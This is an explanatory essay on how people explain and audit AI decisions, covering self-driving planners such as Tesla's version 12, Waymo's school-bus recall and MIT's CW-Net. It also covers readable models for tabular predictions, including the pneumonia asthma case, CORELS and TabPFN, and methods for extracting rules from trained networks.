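The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes planning as two steps that often complement each other. The first searches for a path that avoids collisions, and the second refines it into a smooth path that the vehicle can physically follow.

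A planner can compare paths with a cost function, which adds up penalties that engineers have chosen. Suppose a van is blocking the lane. Waiting behind it carries a penalty of 10 for the delay. Pulling out carries a penalty of 4 for crossing the centre line and 3 for passing close to the van, or 7 in total, so the car pulls out. If an oncoming car adds 6, the total for pulling out rises to 13 and the car waits. Engineers can also forbid some paths, such as any that crosses the stop line at a red light.

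Anyone can see why the car pulled out by looking up the penalties. Choosing penalties that work everywhere is harder. If the van is waiting in a queue at traffic lights rather than parked, for example, the car should stay behind it however long the delay. Somebody then has to write a rule for queues, and the rule base grows much as those of expert systems did.

### Learning to drive by imitation

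In the end-to-end design, one network takes in camera images and outputs either a path or steering and pedal commands. It learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one such network and its full training method. The network has 68 million weights, only slightly more than AlexNet. Its inputs are the current image from the front camera, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three target points that mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead.

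The developers trained the network in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving recordings. The chipmaker NVIDIA used 80,000 hours to train its driving model Alpamayo 1, and the smaller network beat that model in one simulator.

A network trained to imitate recorded driving can match the recordings for the wrong reasons. Cars mostly hold their speed, so a network can predict a driver's next speed quite well by copying the current one. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also steer straight for the target points, even when one of them lies off the road. These are shortcuts, like detecting a collapsed lung by looking for the chest drain used to treat it.

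KE:SAI addressed this by at first withholding the inputs that the network might rely on too heavily. In the first stage, the network learned only to interpret the scene, for example by marking the positions of other vehicles. In the second, it learned to plan a path and could use the car's speed. In the last stage, it could also use the three target points, but each was hidden 91% of the time, so all three were missing in about 75% of the examples (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91).

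Forks in the road caused a different problem. If half the recorded drivers go left and half go right, the single path with the smallest average error runs between the two, where there may be no road. The developers therefore used a planner that learns the range of plausible paths and chooses one.

None of these repairs was a driving rule. When a network braked too late, nobody added an instruction to brake earlier.

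### Tesla's version 12

Tesla made the best-known switch from written to trained driving with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated in a live video in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk as saying that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++, a programming language, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no code instructing the car to slow down for speed bumps or defining a roundabout. It had learned from videos of people driving Teslas.

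The car had also learned human drivers' habits. At one stop sign, it slowed down, rolled over the painted line and continued. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop at such signs. At that rate, a million recordings of cars at stop signs would include 5,000 full stops. Musk said regulators had insisted on full stops and Tesla had given the system special training to make them. At another point, the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene.

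Musk's claim applied to only part of Tesla's driving software at first. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing*, reports that hand-written rules still handled highway driving until the end of September 2024, though a network had taken over in cities earlier that year. It is also unclear from Musk's remark how much written code still surrounds the network, for example to turn its path into pedal commands or to override a dangerous path.

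Figures that Tesla owners collected suggest that replacing the written highway rules with a network improved highway driving. The distance between critical interventions by the driver on highways rose from 85 miles across the various builds of version 12.5 to 724 miles in version 13.2. In cities, where both versions already used a network, it rose only from 21 to 40 miles. The 85-mile figure includes builds that still used the written highway rules, and Hetzner notes that progress looks much steadier if one counts only from the switch. This is consistent with the idea that replacing the rules brought a large part of the gain. But the evidence is weak because the owners were volunteers and version 13.2 ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer.

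US regulators have mostly looked at how the cars behave. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car reportedly entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation was preliminary, so the reports do not establish what caused the crashes.

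A driver is supposed to supervise those cars, as Musk did, but Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began using a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, and that the agency is auditing how the company certified them. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) summarizes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

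### A rule that every driver knows

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the flashing ends. In autumn 2025, driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the lights were still flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

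Waymo explained the problem in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

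According to Waymo, this happened because people had designed the car both to wait for school buses and to keep out of their way, and a change elsewhere in the software brought the two aims into conflict. On that account, the problem was closer to the trouble with XCON, where a new rule could change what an old one did, than to a network failing to learn a simple rule. Waymo does not say how much of the prediction method was learned.

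Both aims had names, so the repair was easy to state. Waiting for a school bus now takes priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo began installing the update on November 5, 44 days after the first known incident, and finished on November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. After documenting 19 violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would do so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient.

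The update apparently did not end the school bus violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

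One of the later incidents had a quite different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other cars passed the same bus.

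This time it made no difference which of the two aims had priority. The rule begins "if a school bus has its signals on", and the car misjudged whether that was true. MYCIN would have made the same kind of error if a doctor had misread a Gram stain.

### Traffic law as a check on the network

Some engineers want to keep the trained planner and put written rules around it. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes a system from two companies, Ignite by FORVIA HELLA and Oxford Semantic Technologies. The companies translate traffic laws into rules that a computer can apply, and a reasoning program continuously checks the car's behaviour against them.

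A rule that checks the network's proposed paths might reject any path that passes a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Because the check does not depend on how the network arrived at a path, it can catch a mistake that nobody would find by reading the weights. A rule for stop signs could reject a rolling stop, even if nearly every driver in the training videos had made one.

The checker still needs input to tell whether its conditions are met. On January 12, it would have received the same "No" and let the car pass. Its developers also have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict, since a car may need to cross a solid line to make way for an ambulance.

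The checker can show that a path broke none of the rules it contains. But usually many paths are lawful, and the checker can't show why the network chose one of them. The two companies therefore overstate what their system does when they say it gives evidence of why a vehicle made each decision.

Mixed designs are common in practice. Waymo combines predictions with designed priorities and human assistants, and the robotaxi company Motional has tested a learned planner backed by a separate emergency braking system. *Mosaic* (2026) presents a general framework for combining rule-based and learned planners.

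### Concepts inside the planner

Another way to find out why a car did something is to have the driving model give a reason. In *DrivingBench* (2026), an AI model that handles both images and text drives a real Toyota Corolla at up to 3.5 metres per second. With each command, it must give about thirty words on what it sees and what the command is for. According to the instructions, this reason "never changes what the car does", so it could be entirely wrong without affecting the drive. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines whether the reasoning such models give is faithful to their behaviour.

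Researchers at MIT and Motional tried to make the reason for a driving decision part of the decision itself. They published their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026. Motional's planner is a network that turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene, then scores the possible paths in its last stage. CW-Net sits between the summary and the scoring, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

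1. The researchers trained it on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
2. While the car is driving, it converts the planner's internal summary into a probability for each concept.
3. The last stage has to use these probabilities when it chooses a path, and the person in the car can see them on a display.

The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov, one of the researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving ability differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

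On a test track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, which supported the display's explanation over the driver's. Counterfactual explanations use the same idea of changing one thing and seeing whether the decision changes.

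The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the display gave "close to cyclist" a low probability, and the driver became more careful. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, later analysis found that the car's detection software had registered the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner was choosing unsafe paths, and the emergency braking system was overriding them.

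Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the braking came from outside the planner. CW-Net explains the path the planner chooses, which the car does not always follow. A concept can also faithfully report a mistake, as with the vehicle that was not there. Because training rewarded CW-Net for imitating the old planner, small differences between the probabilities could carry information that their labels do not describe.

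The researchers also tested whether the concepts helped people predict what a car would do. Predictions improved in two online studies, one with 9 Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 people that compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The tests covered one type of planner and a limited range of situations, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. Nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes. Motional began carrying passengers in Las Vegas with no one at the wheel on December 2, 2026 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026), so those cars have no driver who could act on a warning from the display.

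### Finding and fixing the cause of an error

When a written planner makes a mistake, engineers can replay the situation and look for the rule or penalty responsible. With an end-to-end network, they can replay the calculation just as exactly, but it consists of millions of unlabeled multiplications. They have to experiment instead, as KE:SAI did in more than 50 training experiments, including some that failed.

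Engineers may still find a short explanation for what a trained network does. Tesla's car rolled through the stop sign because the people it imitated do so. The engineers didn't need to examine the network's internals to work that out, because they could count how often drivers in the training data came to a full stop.

Repairs to trained driving software are less certain than repairs to written rules. Training on more examples of full stops makes the car more likely to stop fully, but it also changes weights that affect other situations, so engineers have to retest those. A written rule is easier to change on its own, although Waymo's experience shows that a clear diagnosis and a targeted repair may not fix the problem.

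A trained planner can handle situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. Safety figures do not yet show how much this helps. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Waymo's safety chief says that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That is the company's own figure, and because Waymo's software mixes learned and designed parts, the figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

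Tests also give a weaker guarantee than a written rule. Suppose a network stops properly at 10,000 stop signs in a row. Its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a network with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing the test. A rule that overrides the network applies at every stop sign the car recognizes, including those in places where nobody has tested the car.

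## Predictions from tables of data, where short rules often do as well

A bank deciding on a loan works from a table with a row for each past customer and columns such as age, income and missed payments. Somebody chose and named each column, so an if-then rule can use it directly. A column also means the same thing in every row, whereas a given pixel may show an ear in one photograph and a wall in the next. A neural network therefore has much less to learn than it does with images, and simpler models often predict about as well.

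### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project in which several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The predictions would let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home.

Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. On a second set, of 14,199 patients, they led by only about 0.02.

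Another method in the comparison learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but could be read by people. One rule predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that these patients often sought help sooner. A program that used their lower death rate to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that produced it. Testing the program on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those with asthma had received intensive care too and the prediction that they would survive was usually right.

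The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

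### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of patients in 2015 with a generalised additive model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = constant + f1(age) + f2(temperature) + f3(asthma) + …

Logistic regression has the same form but uses only straight lines, while these curves can take whatever shape fits the data. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying. A patient with the average risk of about 10% has a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk. A doctor can see how much each feature contributed.

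A plain additive model cannot represent an interaction such as XOR, because it adds separate effects. The researchers therefore included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features and displayed each as a coloured map. One map shows that cancer adds most to the risk in the youngest patients, perhaps because they have had it since childhood.

The table compares this model with two methods that combine many decision trees. A random forest averages its trees' predictions, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The second column of results comes from a larger study on predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

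| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The 1990s network, with its lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, would have scored about the same as the additive model with pairs.

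The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Doctors could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged. To redraw it, doctors have to rely on medical knowledge, because the records cannot show how patients with asthma would have fared without intensive care.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The 1990s rules had not revealed either pattern. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too. Removing asthma alone would therefore have left it unsafe.

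The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon. The model that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000, so nobody is likely to read them all. But the program can sort the graphs by how much each adds to a given patient's risk. For one patient, the first item on the sorted list was 40 earlier hospital stays.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should make decisions about matters like parole and medical treatment with models they can read directly. The usual alternative is to use a black box, a model too complicated or secret to follow, and explain it with a second model.

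Rudin's first objection is that a second model built to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong about it. If it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a false explanation.

A simple model fitted to another model's scores can also give the same answers using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

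Complicated models also create more opportunities for clerical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake on their form.

The strength of these objections depends heavily on Rudin's claim that readable models usually don't make many more mistakes. For tables with meaningful columns, Rudin reports little difference between simple and complex methods. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model, which needed no separate explanation, won one of the prizes, and Rudin found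 no difference in performance between the two approaches.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Both would allow a network that is clearly more accurate, though Rudin had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed one.

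Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, and suggests using networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the throat of a typical sparrow. People can see which parts the network compared, but the network still computes the similarity from features that nobody has named.

### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's main example is a rule list for the same task as COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced it with a program called CORELS from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

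1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Older programs such as RIPPER build a list one rule at a time and may miss a better combination. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus 0.005 for each rule. An extra rule therefore has to correct at least 0.5% of the cases, or about 31 people here.

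CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, and even three of them can be arranged in almost 1.8 million ways. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest penalty any continuation could have. If that is higher than the penalty for the best list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. The list that remains is provably the best for those conditions, training cases and penalty per rule.

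The researchers tested CORELS on 6,907 people in ten rounds, each time training it on nine tenths of them and testing it on a different remaining tenth. The resulting lists had three rules in about seven of the rounds and four in the others. Their average accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. That difference is within the range of chance, which would typically move the accuracy by about 1.8 points in a group of 690 people. Random forests and several other methods did not differ significantly from the rule list either. The comparison with those methods is better evidence about learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

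All these methods are wrong about a third of the time. CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for Black people than for white people. CORELS did not use race in its rule list, even when the researchers made it available. But Black people in these records tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4, compared with 2.6), which may explain the difference. The rule list is no fairer than COMPAS on this measure, but a defendant's lawyer can see which rule applied and challenge it.

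### Why there may be a simple model among the good ones

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this set to argue that accurate simple models should be common. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a short version:

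1. Suppose the set is large enough to contain some complicated model together with every model that differs from it only slightly.
2. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model close to it.
3. Then the simple model close to the first one is also in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best.

The set of models with about the same accuracy tends to be large when the outcome is partly random, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Two people of the same age and with the same criminal record may have different outcomes by chance, and a model that uses only those features cannot predict both correctly. A more complicated model can fit chance patterns in its training data, but these do not recur in new cases.

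The argument fails if either assumption is false. The second is false for parity (whether an odd number of switches are on), because no short list of rules about single switches approximates it well. The first is less likely to hold when there is little randomness. For example, people almost always agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, so a model that picks up finer details can keep improving.

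*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a practical test for whether an accurate simple model exists for a table of data. One probably does if several very different methods score about the same, as they do on the re-arrest data.

A simple model that predicts well does not explain how another model works, because equally good models can rely on different features, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) points out. The CORELS list therefore does not show how COMPAS reaches its scores. When many models predict well, though, people can choose among them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a program that lists small decision trees from best to worst, so an expert can pick one whose conditions make sense.

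### Networks that have practised on artificial tables

For many years, boosted trees were the standard choice for predicting from tables, ahead of neural networks. That has changed with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many artificial tables. The user gives the network past cases with their outcomes and new cases without them, and it predicts the missing outcomes without changing its weights.

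Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a leading example, a model released in September 2026 that has 220 million weights and can handle tables of up to a million rows. The company tested it on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues selected these by hand from 1,053 (*TabArena*, 2025). The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons.

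| Model | Elo rating on TabArena |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 |
| TabFM, Google's foundation model | 1780 |
| RealMLP, a conventional network | 1474 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1404 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1394 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1352 |

The last four ratings are for versions that researchers had tuned to each table and combined from several settings. Based on its lead in the ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), an earlier version of TabPFN predicted loan defaults better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 tables. Rudin's remark that methods perform similarly on tables therefore no longer holds as a general rule. But Elo ratings count wins, however narrow, so they do not measure how much accuracy a bank would gain by switching.

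Foundation models do less well on some kinds of table. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 tables and found that tuned conventional methods did better than foundation models on very large tables and on grouped data, where a model has to make predictions for a new group, such as a hospital that was not in its training data. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap, but Prior Labs reports that tuned conventional networks still lead on the full sets of large, grouped and time-ordered tables.

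Researchers understand little about how tabular foundation models compute their predictions, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). Each prediction depends on all the past cases the user supplied as well as on the model's weights. But foundation models can help people build readable models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026), they supplied conditions that CORELS combined into a list of if-then rules.

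### How much accuracy readable rules give up

Additive models often predict as well as neural networks. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger tables with more columns. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 tables. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model like Caruana's, had the highest average AUC, 0.919, just ahead of two kinds of boosted trees at 0.917. But it had more than 2,000 components on an average real table. Three smaller models, with about 100 components each, averaged between 0.905 and 0.912. Neither study included the latest foundation models.

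The loss in performance from using short rules varies greatly from one table to another. In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) trained a special network in which each unit uses only a few features. Listing every combination of those features' values turns each unit into an exact rule. The researchers, who work for a company that sells the method, compared it with TabM, a strong conventional network, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

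| Data | Short rules | TabM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.001 |
| Bank customers | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.025 |
| Housing | 0.931 | 0.967 | 0.036 |
| Forest type | 0.855 | 0.980 | 0.125 |

Short rules lose almost nothing in predicting re-arrest, where chance plays a large part. The losses for bank customers and housing also look small, although on housing the rules fall twice as far short of a perfect score as the network does. On forest type they fall about seven times as far short. TabM's near-perfect score there shows that the columns predict the outcome very well, so a short set of rules has much more detail to miss. Longer rule sets might recover some of that detail, but Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can't follow a rule set beyond a certain size.

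## Extracting a readable rule set from a trained network

CORELS learned its short rules for predicting re-arrest directly from a table of data. A hospital or company that already uses a trained network may instead want rules that describe that network. The network can be converted exactly into a decision tree, but the tree is usually far too big to read, so researchers look for a shorter rule set that gives the same answer as the network on most inputs. The share of inputs on which the two agree is called the rule set's fidelity.

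*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) distinguishes two main ways to extract rules from a trained network. A decompositional method finds the conditions that activate each unit and combines them into rules about the inputs. A pedagogical method ignores the units and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs for many inputs. Lal and Mithal associate decompositional methods with higher fidelity to the network and pedagogical ones with rules that are easier to understand.

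### Reading rules off the units

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik devised a well-known decompositional method in the early 1990s. It produces M-of-N rules, which require a minimum number of the conditions on a list to hold, as in the earlier example of "at least 10 of 20 signs". This form suits a unit that adds up weighted inputs.

Suppose a unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 5. Each input is 1 if the patient has a given symptom and 0 otherwise. The weights are 3.1 for fever, 3.0 for a cough, 2.9 for aching muscles, 0.2 for a rash and 0.1 for hiccups.

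1. Group the inputs with similar weights. Here fever, cough and aching muscles form one group, and rash and hiccups form another.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 3 for the first group and 0.15 for the second.
3. Drop any group that cannot change the result. The first group contributes 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second adds at most 0.3, which never carries the total past 5.
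4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights held fixed, to repair errors that the averaging caused.
5. Write the rule. If the threshold stays near 5, the unit is on when the patient has at least two of fever, cough and aching muscles.

The rule for the network's output then refers to the hidden units. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules that people had already written, so many hidden units had names from the start. Hidden units in an ordinary network have no names, so a reader has to trace each rule back to the inputs.

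Most older decompositional methods assume that a unit is nearly always fully on or fully off, but a ReLU can output any positive number, so Lal and Mithal's program stores a formula with each rule. In their worked example, a network with two hidden units classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from their colour and size. The program reduces the network to a single rule: a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. The rule is exact, but the network only handles six kinds of tomato.

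In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) use the training examples to connect one layer to the next. Their network for XOR has hidden layers of four and two units, and each unit's output lies between −1 and 1.

1. A standard tree-learning program looks for a rule that gives the right answer from the outputs of the second hidden layer. It finds that the answer is "no" if one of the units is at most −0.372, and "yes" otherwise.
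2. The program then looks for conditions in the first hidden layer that make this unit fall to −0.372 or below. It finds that this happens when a certain unit is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
3. Finally, it looks for the inputs behind each of these conditions. The first holds when both switches are off, and the second when both are on.

Joined together, the rules say "no" when both switches are off or both are on, and "yes" otherwise.

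Trieu and Son tested the method on 1,000 made-up rows of ten numbers between 0 and 1. The right answer was "yes" if exactly one of the first two numbers rounded to 1. In a harder version, the answer depended on whether an odd number of the first three rounded to 1.

| Model | Two numbers matter | Three numbers matter |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree learned from the data | 84.4% | 52.3% |
| Network | 96.3% | 91.9% |
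| Rules extracted from the network | 94.0% | 83.4% |

The decision tree did badly because it chooses one feature at a time, and no single number is informative here. The network had learned how the numbers interact, and the extracted rules kept much of the resulting gain. They also showed that only a few hidden units mattered. Trieu and Son cut the harder network from 128 hidden units to 10, and it still reached 92.1%.

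The rules are harder to use as an explanation. Trieu and Son do not say how many there were, and they accept that the rule program, which grows in proportion to the network, may be hard to inspect. They also measure fidelity by comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's, rather than by counting how often the two give the same answer. With accuracies of 83.4% and 91.9%, the rules and the network could agree on between 75.3% and 91.5% of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

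### Using the network as an oracle

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree to imitate the network, in the mid-1990s. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as the tree grows, since 1,000 examples split evenly five times leave only about 31 in each branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples and labelling them with the network.

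1. Replace the labels of the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Choose the branch where another test could help most. TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A branch that receives 10% of inputs and gets 30% of them wrong scores 0.03, so it comes before one that receives 40% and gets 5% wrong, which scores 0.02.
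3. If few examples reach that branch, make up more that resemble the data and meet all the conditions leading there. Get the network's answer for each.
4. Choose the test that best separates the network's different answers. It can be an M-of-N test.
5. Repeat until each branch has nearly uniform answers or the tree reaches a size limit.

In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton fitted a different kind of tree, called a soft decision tree, to a network that recognized handwritten digits. Each test in the tree uses a weighted sum of all the pixels to give a probability of taking the right-hand branch, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. The network classified 99.2% of new digits correctly. A soft tree trained on the correct labels reached 94.5% at best, while one trained on the network's answers reached 96.8%. The network's answers are more informative than labels because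 they are probabilities, which can show that a badly written 7 looks a little like a 1. But the better tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network, and each of its tests had a weight for every pixel.

A more recent pedagogical method evolves its rules. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with 100 rule sets and scores each by how often its output matches the network's. It then recombines and alters the better ones for 200 generations. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. The table shows average results for three medical datasets, with networks trained on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 90% of the range.

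| Data | Conditions, scored on matching only | Conditions, brevity also rewarded | Accuracy of the longer rules | Accuracy of the shorter rules | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 73 | 1.9 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Heart disease | 75 | 6.5 | 87.6% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Diabetes | 101 | 13.9 | 71.2% | 71.6% | 72.6% |

Removing most of the conditions barely lowered the scores. But the network may not have been necessary, because short rules that the researchers evolved directly from the patients' records scored 95.7%, 86.9% and 70.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that simple models often do well on tabular data.

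These figures are accuracies, and Kodavanti and colleagues do not report fidelity. The difference matters most for patients with extreme measurements, whom the researchers kept out of training. Among such patients in the heart disease data, the short rules were right 83.1% of the time and the network 74.4%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.7% of them. The rules made better predictions, but anyone who used them to learn how the network treats these patients would sometimes get the wrong answer.

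The researchers also tried to extract rules without any patient records, by choosing random values within each feature's range and recording the network's outputs. Accuracy on ordinary patients fell to 88.3%, 83.3% and 70.5%. Random values produce combinations that rarely occur in real patients, so the rules also had to imitate the network's behaviour on cases it was poorly trained to handle. TREPAN reduces this problem by generating examples that resemble the data.

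### How fidelity grows with the size of the rule

Language models pose a further difficulty because the words of a text are often poor conditions for a rule. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models adapted to yes-or-no tasks such as detecting spam or sarcasm. They used a technique that translates a model's internal state into scores for words, and turned those scores into on-or-off variables. The variable "bad", for example, is on if "bad" is among the highest-scoring words at any point in the text, in a chosen range of layers. Their program keeps the variables that best separate the model's two answers, gives each a weight and compares the total with a threshold.

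| What the rule can use | Average fidelity over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always gives the commoner answer) | 53.7% |
| 1 variable | 76.7% |
| 2 variables | 81.1% |
| 16 variables | 88.8% |

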